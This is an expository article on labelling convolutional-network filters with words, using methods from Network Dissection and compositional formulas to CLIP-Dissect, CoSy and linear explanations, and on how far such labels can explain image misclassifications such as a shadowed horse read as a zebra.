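# Labelling Convolutional Filters in Words to Explain Image Misclassifications

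## Filters, labels and what it means to explain an error

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and outputs one class from a fixed list, such as horse, zebra or dome. Through the 2010s the leading image classifiers were convolutional neural networks, which compute their answer from the responses of hundreds or thousands of learned pattern detectors called filters. Programmers do not decide what a filter will detect. Training starts from random numbers and adjusts them, using a large collection of photographs with known classes, until the network's outputs mostly match those classes. Researchers then have to find out what each filter has learned to detect.

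One way to record what a filter responds to is to label it in words, such as "stripes" or "wheels". When a classifier gets a photograph wrong, some researchers check which filters responded strongly and give those filters' labels as the reason for the mistake. These explanations are short and easy to understand, but whether they are true depends on how the filters' responses affect the classifier's answer and how well the labels describe the filters.

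Convolutional networks now compete with vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate every patch to every other. Transformers have gained ground in the 2020s, helped by very large training sets. Convolutional networks remain popular where data is scarce, and *X-Distill* (2026) gives medical diagnostics and factory quality control as examples. They also suit small hardware. Le, Le and Vo (2026), in *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment*, describe them as the standard baseline on embedded accelerators and the dominant type on low-power microcontrollers, where transformers are still hard to run. On larger machines the two designs can perform similarly. Bayer, Bhat and Maier (2026), in *Benchmarking CNN-based Models against Transformer-based Models for Abdominal Multi-Organ Segmentation*, compared one convolutional network with three part-transformer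 networks at outlining organs in CT scans. The convolutional network scored 0.945 on a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1, and the best of the others scored 0.934, a difference that Bayer and his co-authors call minor.

### How a filter works

A filter in the first layer of a network is a small grid of numbers called weights, often three by three. The network lays this grid over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the brightness of the pixel under it, and adds up the products. For example, a filter might have −1 all down the left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. Over a patch of even brightness, the products add up to 0. Over a patch with black (0) on the left and white (1) on the right, the sum is 3, and over the mirror image of that patch it is −3. Most networks then replace negative sums with zero, a step called ReLU, so this filter responds to edges that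 go from dark to light, left to right, and outputs 0 for the reverse.

The network repeats the calculation with the same weights at every position in the image. The results form a new grid, the filter's feature map, which is high wherever the pattern occurs. The filter's activation is the strength of its response, either at one place in the feature map or averaged over all of it. (Papers also say unit, channel or neuron for a filter, though some keep "neuron" for one filter at one position.)

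Filters in the second layer take the first layer's feature maps as input instead of the pixels. Each has a small grid of weights for every feature map below it, so it can combine, say, a dark-to-light edge with a light-to-dark edge just to the right and respond to a thin bright bar. A filter further up can combine several parallel bars into something close to stripes. The area of the image that affects a single response also grows, from 3 × 3 pixels with one layer of three-by-three filters to 5 × 5 with two layers and 7 × 7 with three. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), a study of the classifier GoogLeNet, reports edges in the early layers and, in the later ones, more sophisticated shapes and parts of objects, such as floppy ears and dog snouts. The study used GoogLeNet because its filters seemed unusually meaningful to people, so other networks may be harder to interpret.

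### From feature maps to a class score

The network finally turns all these feature maps into one number per class, the class score (or logit), and outputs the class with the highest score. Older networks did this with several fully connected layers, in which every number feeds into every number of the next layer. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed the much simpler step of averaging each feature map of the last convolutional layer down to a single number, partly because fully connected layers tend to overfit. In that design, each class had its own feature map. Later networks let all classes share the feature maps and learn a weight for every pairing of a class with a filter. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) worked out what can be inferred from a network that ends this way.

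Write $f_k(x,y)$ for the feature map of filter $k$ in the last convolutional layer, and $N$ for the number of positions in it. The average is

$$a_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)$$

and the score of class $c$ is

$$s_c = \sum_k w(c,k)\,a_k$$

where $w(c,k)$ is the learned weight of filter $k$ for class $c$. The product $w(c,k)\,a_k$ is the filter's contribution to the class. In the networks that Zhou and colleagues built, the last layer has 1,024 filters, so each of the 1,000 class scores is a sum of 1,024 contributions. Many networks also add a constant for each class; Zhou and colleagues set it to zero, having found that it made little or no difference to performance. (Their formula has a plain sum where their text has an average. *Staging Epileptogenesis with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) writes out the average, as here. The two differ only by the factor $N$, which the weights can absorb.)

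An error means that some wrong class has outscored the true one. Subtracting one score from the other gives

$$s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{true}} = \sum_k \big[w(\text{wrong},k) - w(\text{true},k)\big]\,a_k$$

This is the score gap, and it divides the error fully among the filters, with one more term for the difference between the classes' constants if the network has them. A filter can respond very strongly and still contribute nothing to the error if its weights for the two classes are equal. Because activations after a ReLU are never negative, the sign of each filter's term depends only on its weights for the two classes, and the image affects only the term's size.

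The gap is also safer to interpret than either score alone. Adding the same amount to filter $k$'s weight for every class shifts every score equally, so the ranking of the classes does not change. However, the filter's contribution to the "zebra" score changes, possibly even in sign, while its term in the gap stays the same.

The sum cannot show the effect of a missing response. A filter that did not respond adds zero, even if its usual response would have led the network to choose the true class. Finding such a filter requires comparing the misclassified photograph with ones that the network classified correctly.

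All this is exact for the last convolutional layer when only an average and a weighted sum follow it, which is not the case in every network. Zhou and colleagues had to remove the fully connected layers from AlexNet and VGGnet, two well-known classifiers, and train the networks further to get this structure. VGGnet's error rate on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, rose from 31.2 to 33.4 per cent. AlexNet's rose from 42.6 to 51.1 per cent, and fell to 44.9 only after they added two convolutional layers.

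It does not hold for earlier layers either. A filter that detects edges has no weight for "zebra". Its output passes through more filters and ReLUs, and its effect on the score depends on the other filters' activations. The usual approximation multiplies the filter's activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the class score changes with that activation. (In the last layer the gradient with respect to $a_k$ is $w(c,k)$, so the approximation is exact.) *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses this method, but warns that there is reason to think none of the existing methods is quite right. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, note that it is prone to noise, and used Integrated Gradients instead for most of their analysis. That method adds up gradients in steps along a path from a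 neutral baseline to the actual input, so that the contributions sum to the change in output from the baseline. It is still one of several conventions for dividing up a joint effect.

### Three claims in one sentence

Suppose a photograph shows a horse in the shadow of a slatted fence, and the network outputs "zebra". A filter labelled "striped" in the last layer responded strongly to the photograph.

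It is tempting to say that the network got the horse wrong because the striped filter fired. That sentence makes three claims:

1. The filter detects stripes in general, in other photographs as well as this one.
2. In this photograph, the bands of shadow set it off.
3. Its response changed the prediction: without it, the network would have output "horse".

Any of these can be false while the other two are true, and each needs evidence of its own.

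This photograph can hardly show whether the filter detects stripes. Testing that requires recording the filter's responses to a large and varied set of pictures, then measuring how well the label "striped" separates the pictures, or parts of pictures, that produce strong responses from the rest. The label may be too broad, if the filter responds only to upright stripes, or too narrow, if it also responds to something unrelated, as many filters do.

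Even if the label is good, the filter may have responded to the slats of the fence in the horse photograph rather than to the shadow. The first check is whether the feature map for this image is high over the shadow or over the fence. Other methods trace a response back to the pixels. The method in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) sets all activations in the layer to zero except the chosen one, then runs the network's operations roughly in reverse to reconstruct the pattern that produced it. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) describes a simpler alternative, the gradient of a single activation with respect to the image, and notes that the 2013 method does not compute a true gradient. A person still has to judge whether the resulting picture shows shadow, and the review *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) describes this subjectivity as a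 major limitation of such methods. Painting out the shadow and running the network again would be a more direct test.

The claim about the prediction needs its own evidence, because a filter can respond strongly without contributing much to the class score. Melander and colleagues computed the contributions of filters in many layers of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, for 50,000 ImageNet photographs. At every layer they examined, the contributions were concentrated in fewer filters than the activations were, and a highly active filter could lower the class score. A list of the strongest responses is therefore weak evidence about why the network chose a class.

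For a last-layer filter, comparing its term with the score gap shows whether the error depended on that filter. If the term is larger than the whole gap, removing the filter's response while leaving the other filters unchanged puts "horse" back above "zebra". If the term is positive but smaller, the filter contributed to the lead of "zebra", but "zebra" would have beaten "horse" without it. To correct the error, "horse" must also beat every other class. If several filters each have a term larger than the gap, naming one of them as the cause is rather arbitrary. In earlier layers the contributions are approximate, and switching the filter off to see whether the output changes gives better evidence.

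### Why a heatmap is not enough

The more familiar way to explain a classifier's output is a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of the photograph that counted most. Researchers were making such maps early on. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) already kept apart a picture of what a network has learned about a class in general and a map of the pixels that matter in one particular image. The version most closely related to filters is the class activation map of Zhou and colleagues:

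$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w(c,k)\,f_k(x,y)$$

At each position, the class activation map for class $c$ is the sum of all the filters' responses, each multiplied by its weight for that class. The average of the map over all positions is exactly the class score. Zhou and colleagues enlarge the map to the size of the photograph and overlay it. For one picture of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat part below.

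These maps are fairly good at locating objects. Zhou and colleagues tested this by drawing boxes around the bright regions, using a network trained without boxes. It failed on 37.1 per cent of the images with a hand-made rule for choosing boxes, and on 42.9 per cent without the rule. Among networks trained with boxes, AlexNet failed on 34.2 per cent and GoogLeNet on 26.7 per cent.

But a heatmap shows only location. The class score for "zebra" can be broken down in a table with a row for every filter and a column for every position, where each cell holds the filter's weighted response at that position, divided by $N$. With 1,024 filters and 14 × 14 feature maps, the table has about 200,000 cells. The column totals are the heatmap (up to the factor $N$), and the row totals are the filters' contributions. Both sets of totals add up to the class score, but neither set determines the other. If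 the heatmap for "zebra" is bright over the horse's flank, the cause may be the bands of shadow or just the outline of the body, which horses and zebras share. Someone who already suspects the shadow will probably see the map as confirmation.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* makes the same complaint about heatmaps, and adds that totals by filter also lose a lot of information because they omit where each filter responded. Labels make the row totals readable by showing, for example, how much of the zebra score came from "striped". But labels also lose detail. GoogLeNet has several filters for floppy ears, which appear to differ in the ears' droop, length and surroundings, and "floppy ear" would fit them all. Other patterns, such as the glittering path that sunlight makes across rippled water, have no good everyday name.

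## Labelling filters by overlap with annotated images

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced an automatic way to find out what a filter detects in general. They ran a trained network on images in which people had already marked and named what was there. They then named each filter after the concept whose marked areas best matched the filter's strongest responses.

Earlier researchers looked at the image patches that activated a filter most strongly and wrote down what the patches had in common. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the same work, that people cannot keep doing this as networks grow. The automatic procedure needs only the annotated images, with no further training of the network and no new human judgements.

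### The annotated images

The images on which researchers record a filter's responses in order to label it are called a probing dataset. Bau and his co-authors made theirs by merging five existing collections, and named it Broden, for "broadly and densely labeled". Its concepts are of six kinds:

| Kind | Concepts | Average number of images per concept | What the annotation covers |
|---|---|---|---|
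| Scene | 468 | 38 | the whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | outlined areas |
| Part | 234 | 854 | outlined areas |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | outlined areas |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | the whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | every pixel, assigned automatically |

Bau and colleagues give a total of 1,197 concepts. The kinds add up to 1,376, presumably because some words count under more than one.

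To merge the collections, they combined synonyms, ignored position words such as "left", and dropped any concept with fewer than ten images. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel on the left front leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

### From strong responses to a label

The procedure starts by running every Broden image through the network and recording the filter's activation at every position of every feature map. From all these numbers it finds the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5 per cent of filter $k$'s activations exceed:

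$$P\big(f_k(x,y) > T_k\big) = 0.005$$

Each filter has its own threshold, so a filter whose responses are weak overall still has a set of strongest ones.

A feature map is much coarser than the photograph, so the program enlarges it to the size of the annotated image by interpolating between neighbouring values. It then marks every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. The marked area is the filter's mask for that image.

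The program then compares the mask with the annotations for each concept. Write $M_k(i)$ for the mask of filter $k$ in image $i$, and $L_c(i)$ for the area that has the label $c$. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two share divided by the area that either covers:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_i |M_k(i) \cap L_c(i)|}{\sum_i |M_k(i) \cup L_c(i)|}$$

The program sums over the images before dividing, so the result is one score for the whole dataset, not an average of per-image scores. The sums include only images with at least one annotation of the same kind as $c$. For "striped", only images with a texture label count.

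Bau and colleagues count a filter as a detector of a concept if the IoU is above 0.04. If several concepts pass this threshold, the one with the highest IoU becomes the label. If none does, the filter has no label.

Suppose the striped images cover 14,000 units of area. A filter's mask covers 9,000 units across all the texture images, and 3,000 of these lie on striped ones. The union is 14,000 + 9,000 − 3,000 = 20,000 units, so the IoU is 3,000/20,000 = 0.15. The filter gets the label "striped" unless another concept scores higher. If the overlap were only 800 units, the union would be 22,200 units and the IoU would be 0.036, which is too low for the label.

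An IoU of 0.15 is well above the cut-off, but two-thirds of this filter's mask lies on images without the label "striped", and the mask misses 11,000 of the 14,000 striped units. A filter with a mask of the same size right at the cut-off would overlap only about 885 striped units, and nine-tenths of its mask would lie elsewhere. A reader cannot tell from the label alone which of these filters it belongs to.

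The threshold also makes errors harder to explain, because a filter's weak responses contribute to a class score but its label depends only on the top 0.5 per cent. Zhou, Bau and their co-authors found that looser thresholds gave more filters general labels such as colours and textures. One filter responded most strongly to paintings and another to horses, but with a looser threshold the best label for both was "brown". They chose the tight threshold because it brings out such specific preferences, and an even tighter one found fewer objects. But an error may depend on the weaker preference. A filter labelled "horse" could add to a class score in a photograph with no horse in it because much of the photograph is brown.

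### "Striped" and its near-synonyms

Broden's 47 textures come from the Describable Textures Dataset. Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2013), in *Describing Textures in the Wild*, started from 98 English words for textures from an earlier psychological study. They dropped words that had more to do with surface shape, such as "corrugated", or that did not clearly correspond to anything visible, such as "messy". They also merged similar words, such as "coiled", "spiraled" and "corkscrewed". For the 47 words that remained, they searched the web for pictures, had three paid annotators vote on the candidates, checked the most popular ones themselves and kept 120 per word.

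The full list of words, on the poster *Describing Textures in the Wild* by Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2014), has separate entries for "striped", "banded", "lined" and "stratified". People do not agree on the boundaries between them. The survey *From BoW to CNN* (2018) gives a banded shirt and a striped zebra as examples, while the abstract of *Describing Textures in the Wild* mentions a striped shirt. *Instruction Distillation* (2026) includes written instructions for recognising these textures, and two of those for "banded" contradict each other. One describes parallel lines of varying width and spacing, and the other describes horizontal stripes of equal width.

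When several near-synonyms describe what a filter responds to, its overlap with the annotated images is split among them. In the invented example, suppose 2,500 of the remaining 6,000 units of the mask lie on banded images and 2,000 on lined ones, and each of these words also covers 14,000 units. "Banded" then scores 0.12 and "lined" about 0.095, against 0.15 for "striped". All three pass the cut-off and the filter responds to all three textures, but only "striped" becomes the label. With a slightly different set of pictures, "banded" might have scored highest, and the explanation of the misclassified horse would have referred to a "banded" filter.

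Multiple labels per image reduce this problem somewhat. The dataset's creators chose each picture for one word, but also asked annotators about other words that were likely to fit. They asked about roughly ten words per image, to save money. Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2015), in *Deep filter banks for texture recognition, description, and segmentation*, estimate that this method found every fitting word for at least 75 per cent of the images, and missed about one word in four for another 20 per cent. Broden averages 140 images per texture rather than 120, which suggests that it includes some of these extra labels. If so, some pictures chosen for "banded" also count as "striped".

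The annotators labelled whole images rather than individual stripes, and the texture fills at least 90 per cent of each image. A filter that responds only along the edges of stripes therefore loses score for the gaps between them. The images also differ from a photograph of a horse with bands of shadow across part of the scene. Broden's ordinary photographs have no texture labels, so strong responses to railings in a street scene, for example, count neither for nor against the label "striped".

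The creators of the dataset call its labels subjective because they depend on human judgement as well as on the object. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) treats this as an advantage, using the dataset to study convolutional networks because its categories reflect judgements that people share.

### What human raters made of the labels

Bau and colleagues tested their labels on AlexNet, which they had trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as kitchens and coasts. In an earlier study, three people had described each of AlexNet's filters in a short phrase after looking at the image patches that activated it most strongly. The researchers used the most common phrase, or the one its writer was most confident about if the three disagreed. A filter counted as interpretable if raters then agreed that its phrase was valid.

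For the interpretable filters, raters saw fifteen images with the most strongly activating areas highlighted, together with a word or phrase. They answered yes or no to whether it described most of the highlighted patches. The phrase could come from a person or from the automatic procedure, and the raters did not know which. The results for AlexNet's five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, were:

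| Layer | Interpretable filters | Human labels accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Bau and colleagues consider the labels for filters in the highest layer comparable to human descriptions. They write that in the lowest layer, Broden's words for colours and textures match good descriptions for only a minority of filters.

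Even in conv5, the 71 per cent applies to 194 of the 256 filters, so about 138 filters, or 54 per cent of the layer, have an accepted automatic label. Some of the other 62 might also have good labels, but nobody tested them. The comparison probably favours the human labels a little, because it includes only filters whose human descriptions raters had already approved.

The results for textures are worse. Zhou, Bau and colleagues report that for the 23 texture filters in conv5, raters accepted 39 per cent of the automatic labels and 96 per cent of the human ones. For the 114 object filters, they accepted 75 per cent of the automatic labels and 90 per cent of the human ones. The sample of texture filters is small, but the gap is large. On this evidence, an automatic label such as "striped" deserves less trust than one such as "car".

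The automatic labels sometimes disagreed with the human ones. For one conv4 filter the automatic label was "crosswalk", while people had written "horizontal lines". For another it was "chequered", while people had written "windows". In both cases the two labels fit many of the same pictures, since a crosswalk is a set of parallel lines and a façade full of windows looks like a chequerboard. But they could lead a reader to explain an error differently. If the "crosswalk" filter responded to the horse in slatted shadow, a reader would think from the automatic label that the network had found part of a street, and from the human label that it had found lines. The test cannot settle which label describes the filter better in general, because raters saw only the fifteen images with the strongest responses, and both labels might fit those.

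### Formulas in place of single words

A filter that responds to stripes, bands and lines needs a label that covers all of them. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) kept the masks, the 0.5 per cent threshold and the IoU, but allowed the label to be a logical formula. A pixel counts as "A OR B" if it has either label, as "A AND B" if it has both, and as "NOT A" if it lacks A.

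In the invented example, "striped OR banded OR lined" covers 42,000 units if no image has two of the labels. Its overlap with the mask is 3,000 + 2,500 + 2,000 = 7,500 units and their union is 43,500, so the IoU is 0.17. This is only slightly higher than the 0.15 for "striped" alone, but the formula covers five-sixths of the mask instead of a third.

Trying every formula is impossible. Mu and Andreas used 1,105 concepts, and there are more than $10^{30}$ ways to combine ten of them. They used beam search instead, a method that builds formulas step by step and keeps only the most promising:

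1. Score every single concept and keep the ten with the highest IoU.
2. Extend each of these ten with every other concept, by AND, OR or AND NOT. This gives roughly 33,000 candidates.
3. Score the candidates and keep the best ten.
4. Repeat until the formulas reach the maximum length, then use the best one as the label.

The search can miss the best formula, if its first few concepts score too poorly to stay among the ten.

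Mu and Andreas applied this to the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to recognise scenes. The best single-word labels had an average IoU of 0.059. Allowing formulas of up to ten concepts raised the average to 0.099, an increase of 68 per cent, and longer formulas added little. Some increase was certain, because a longer limit still permits the shorter formulas. A search over so many candidates can also fit chance features of the photographs it uses. Scoring the formulas on photographs the search did not use would show how much of the gain is real.

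The clearest improvement was for a filter whose single-concept label, "bullring", had an IoU of 0.05. The best formula of three concepts scored 0.12 and the best of ten scored 0.17. The ten-concept formula includes bullrings, pitches, volleyball courts, tennis courts, baseball fields and several similar places, and excludes football fields and railings. The filter evidently detects sports fields in general, except football fields. If the filter contributed to an error, "bullring" would be a misleading explanation, especially for a photograph of a tennis court.

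Formulas also distinguish filters that would otherwise share a one-word label. When labels were single words, only 42 per cent of them belonged to just one filter, and "pool table" belonged to 15. With three concepts, 97 per cent of the labels were unique, and with ten all of them were. Identical labels cannot explain why two filters behave differently on the same photograph, although a unique label may still be inaccurate.

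Formulas are harder to read, however. Mu and Andreas examined the ten-concept formulas of 128 filters by hand and judged that 69 per cent of the filters had learned some meaningful combination of concepts, while the rest responded to at least some unrelated ones. Of the 88 meaningful filters, 28 had formulas whose words were not obviously related. By looking at the pictures, Mu and Andreas recognised that the filter labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detects vertical rails, which Broden does not annotate.

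That filter might well respond to a horse behind a slatted fence, and its formula would then be a baffling explanation. The search could not have used "striped" or "lined" either, because Mu and Andreas took their images from ADE20K, one of the collections in Broden, and used only its scenes, objects, parts and colours. Someone has to look at the pictures to turn the formula into "vertical rails", so the procedure again depends on the human judgement it had automated.

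### How much the low scores matter

All these scores are for networks from the 2010s and are now mostly of historical interest. The 2020 formulas gave more precise labels, but their average score was still below 0.1. The objections to such scores apply to any network labelled this way.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, finds Network Dissection unconvincing. Even the best examples have an IoU of only about 0.30, and he sees no explanation for setting the cut-off as low as 0.04. In ResNet, the network with the most distinct labels, only a small fraction of filters pass that cut-off for any concept. Only about a quarter of the concepts match any filter, while up to 37 filters match "airplane". He also objects that a match does not show that the network uses the filter to detect the concept.

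Scores are low partly because the IoU can never exceed the smaller area divided by the larger. If 47 textures divide the texture images equally, "striped" covers about 2.1 per cent of their area. A filter whose mask covers 0.5 per cent of that area therefore cannot score above roughly 0.24 for "striped", even if it responds strongly to stripes and nothing else. A filter that prefers texture images to other photographs, as in the invented example, has a larger mask on them and so can score higher. An IoU of 0.04 means that the shared area is 4 per cent of the combined area, not that the same regions are highlighted in 4 per cent of cases, as Freiesleben describes the cut-off.

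The cut-off is also well above chance, since a mask of the same size scattered at random over the texture images would score about 0.004. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the label is the best of more than a thousand scores, and the best of many random scores is higher than a typical one. Bau and colleagues provide better evidence. They found that random mixtures of AlexNet's filters matched 80 per cent fewer concepts than the filters themselves.

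So a low IoU does not prove a label wrong, but it also does not show what kind of filter the label describes. A filter can score 0.15 because it responds only to stripes and misses most of them, or because most of its strong responses are to something else. The share of the mask that lies on the concept would be more useful than the IoU for explaining an error, because it estimates how often a strong response means that stripes are present. That share is one-third in the invented example.

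Bau and colleagues, who wrote before Freiesleben, gave a reason for not worrying about the exact cut-off. They report that a different value changes how many filters get labels in every network but not the order of the networks. That was enough for comparing networks by the number of distinct concepts their filters matched, where ResNet came first, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. But a stable order doesn't show whether one particular filter detects stripes, because the order could stay the same even if many individual labels were wrong.

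Because few filters have labels, an explanation that lists only the labelled filters in the last layer may omit most of the score gap between "zebra" and "horse". A careful explanation would therefore also state how much of the gap comes from unlabelled filters.

Both procedures also depend on their vocabulary. Zhou, Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a filter gets no suitable label if Broden lacks the concept, and give "the corner of a room" as an example. A filter for something very specific, such as the leg of a wooden stool, may score too low on "chair" to count as a detector. They addressed the vocabulary problem by adding more concepts to later versions of Broden. They also mention that enlarged feature maps can be a few pixels out of place, and that the method cannot find a concept that several filters represent together.

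Mu and Andreas list the same weakness, and add that annotated datasets are expensive and may be biased in what they include or omit. They warn that the lack of a label does not prove that the network has not learned a concept, and that a label does not prove causation, although they used some of their formulas to design altered photographs that changed the network's answer. Combining words expresses more with the same vocabulary, but a formula can still use only concepts that someone has annotated.

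## Labelling filters in free text, and testing the labels

Around 2022, researchers began to replace hand-made annotations with models already trained to connect images with language. A filter's label could then be almost any word or phrase, but it was harder to check because there were no hand-outlined areas to compare it with.

### Matching words to filters with CLIP

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, used CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on images with accompanying text. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a piece of text. Training made the two lists similar when the text belonged to the image, so the similarity of the lists measures how well a word fits a picture. CLIP-Dissect uses this in three steps:

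1. Compute the similarity between every candidate word and every probing image. Each word now has a profile, with one number per image.
2. Run the same images through the classifier and record the filter's activation for each, averaged over the feature map. This is the filter's profile.
3. Compare the filter's profile with the profile of every word. The word that matches best becomes the label.

The images need no annotations, and changing the vocabulary only means editing a text file. Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words. Labelling five layers of ResNet-50 took them just under four minutes, compared with more than four hours for Network Dissection on the same hardware.

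The result depends heavily on how the third step compares profiles. The obvious choice is cosine similarity, which treats each profile as an arrow and measures the angle between them. It works badly, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images that hardly activate the filter. The function that worked best, SoftWPMI, looks only at the filter's 100 strongest images:

$$\mathrm{score}_k(t) = \sum_{x} \log\Big(1 - m_k(x)\,\big[1 - p(t\mid x)\big]\Big) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

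Here $p(t\mid x)$ is the probability that CLIP assigns to word $t$ for image $x$ when choosing among all the candidate words. The number $m_k(x)$ expresses how surely image $x$ belongs to the set that defines filter $k$. It falls evenly from 0.998 for the strongest image to 0.97 for the hundredth. It is 0 for all other images, so they add nothing to the sum.

If a word fits an image perfectly, the image's term is $\log 1 = 0$. If the word does not fit at all, the term is $\log 0.002 \approx -6.2$ for the strongest image and $\log 0.03 \approx -3.5$ for the hundredth. A mismatch on a stronger image lowers the total more, but no single mismatch can rule a word out. In the last part of the formula, $p(t)$ measures how well the word fits the strongest images of an average filter in the same layer. Subtracting its logarithm, weighted by $\lambda$ (which Oikarinen and Weng set to 1), penalises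 words that would fit almost any filter.

The classifier's outputs provide a test with known answers, since the output for "sea lion" should get the label "sea lion". With the 1,000 class names as candidates and ImageNet photographs as probing images, SoftWPMI found the right name for 95.0 per cent of ResNet-50's outputs, and cosine similarity for 15.9 per cent. This test is easier than labelling filters in earlier layers, because only the outputs are trained to match named classes. For the earlier filters, Oikarinen and Weng paid raters to judge how well each label described the ten images that activated the filter most strongly. The labels averaged 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.61 for randomly chosen words.

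In the first layer of ResNet-152, one filter received the label "zebra", although it probably just detects stripes, and another received "underwater", although it probably detects blue. CLIP compares a word with the whole picture, and averaging the feature map discards where the filter responded, so the method easily confuses a pattern with the objects that usually have it. If a later filter were also mislabelled "zebra", it would be circular to explain the misclassified horse by saying that the network classified it as a zebra because its zebra filter responded.

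### Captions, class names and weighted sums

MILAN (Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) writes a caption instead of choosing a word. According to Oikarinen and Weng, Hernandez's team showed people the images that activated a filter most strongly, collected their descriptions, and trained a model to predict such descriptions from the images. MILAN selects captions that are likely for the filter's images but unlikely in general, the same idea as in CLIP-Dissect's formula. The captions can contain anything the model has learned to write, but they still depend on a collection of human descriptions, and many are vague. LaViSE, also from 2022, uses ordinary images with category names to learn a mapping from a network's visual features to words.

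INVERT (2023) returns to annotated data but needs only labels for whole images, not outlines. It looks for the concept, or logical combination of concepts, with the highest AUC, which is the probability that the filter responds more strongly to a random image with the concept than to a random image without it. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance level.

CLIP-Dissect and MILAN take their labels from the images that activate a filter most strongly. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), also by Oikarinen and Weng, tries to describe a filter's whole range of responses. Its labels are weighted sums of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, which predict the filter's activation for every image. The weights come either from the dataset's class labels or from the outputs of SigLIP, a newer model of the same type as CLIP.

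The test for such a label is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated. In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the average correlations were 0.09 for MILAN, 0.12 for Network Dissection, 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.38 for Linear Explanations with SigLIP. Part of that lead comes from longer labels, because the SigLIP version averaged between four and five concepts per filter and reached only 0.24 with one. SigLIP also produced the predictions for the test, which favours labels it had helped to choose. The version of Linear Explanations that chose concepts using class labels instead of SigLIP still reached 0.29 at its full length.

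### Testing a label with generated images

A free-text label may name something that no dataset contains, so Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, generate the test images. They prompt a text-to-image model with the label, run the resulting pictures through the classifier, and compare the filter's activations with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs. If the label is right, the generated pictures should activate the filter more than the photographs do.

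They score the difference in two ways. One is the AUC, here the probability that a generated picture activates the filter more than a control photograph does. The other is the mean activation difference (MAD):

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{\text{mean on generated images} - \text{mean on control images}}{\text{standard deviation on control images}}$$

Kopf and colleagues tried the method on class outputs to check that generated pictures are a fair substitute for real ones. The true class names scored an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 in each of four networks, and random class names scored between 0.44 and 0.49. The outputs were slightly higher for generated pictures than for real ones of the same class, but the two sets of values overlapped heavily.

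In this test, the average AUC for 50 filters in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50 was 0.96 for INVERT, 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.44 for MILAN, so MILAN's labels did no better than chance. MILAN's low score may be partly due to the image generator, since labels such as "white areas" and "similar patterns" are hard to turn into a picture. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that INVERT has an advantage because it chooses its labels by AUC. Kopf and two of her co-authors had also helped to create INVERT. In ResNet-18, all the methods scored lower in the earlier layers.

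CoSy would probably not have caught the "zebra" mistake. A filter for stripes responds more strongly to generated images of zebras than to the control photographs, few of which contain stripes. The label would therefore get an excellent score, even though the filter responds just as strongly to striped awnings and shirts.

### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that many tests share this weakness. They point out that nearly every test compares the filter's activation on each image with whether (or how clearly) the image shows the concept. The tests differ mainly in how they turn this comparison into a score.

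Their example has six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A filter responds to the three pets and to nothing else. Four possible labels score as follows:

| Label | Share of strongly activating images that show the concept | Share of images with the concept that activate the filter strongly | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
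| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Oikarinen and colleagues call the first share recall and the second precision. "Pet" and "animal" both have perfect recall, and "pet", "dog" and "cat" all have perfect precision, so only the IoU distinguishes the right label, "pet", from the others.

Showing people a filter's strongest images and asking whether the label fits them measures only recall. Bau and colleagues tested the labels from Network Dissection this way, as Oikarinen and Weng did with CLIP-Dissect. The share of a filter's mask that lies on a concept is also a kind of recall. Recall is informative only when the concept is much rarer among images in general than among those that strongly activate the filter. Almost every strong response of the pet filter indicates an animal, but every picture in this set contains one.

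To find out which scores have such blind spots, Oikarinen and colleagues took filters with a suitable concept and altered the concept's list in two checks. In one, they deleted a random half of the positive entries to imitate a label that is too narrow. In the other, they doubled the number of positive entries by adding random ones, to imitate a label that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both checks. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90 per cent of the filters in every version of the checks.

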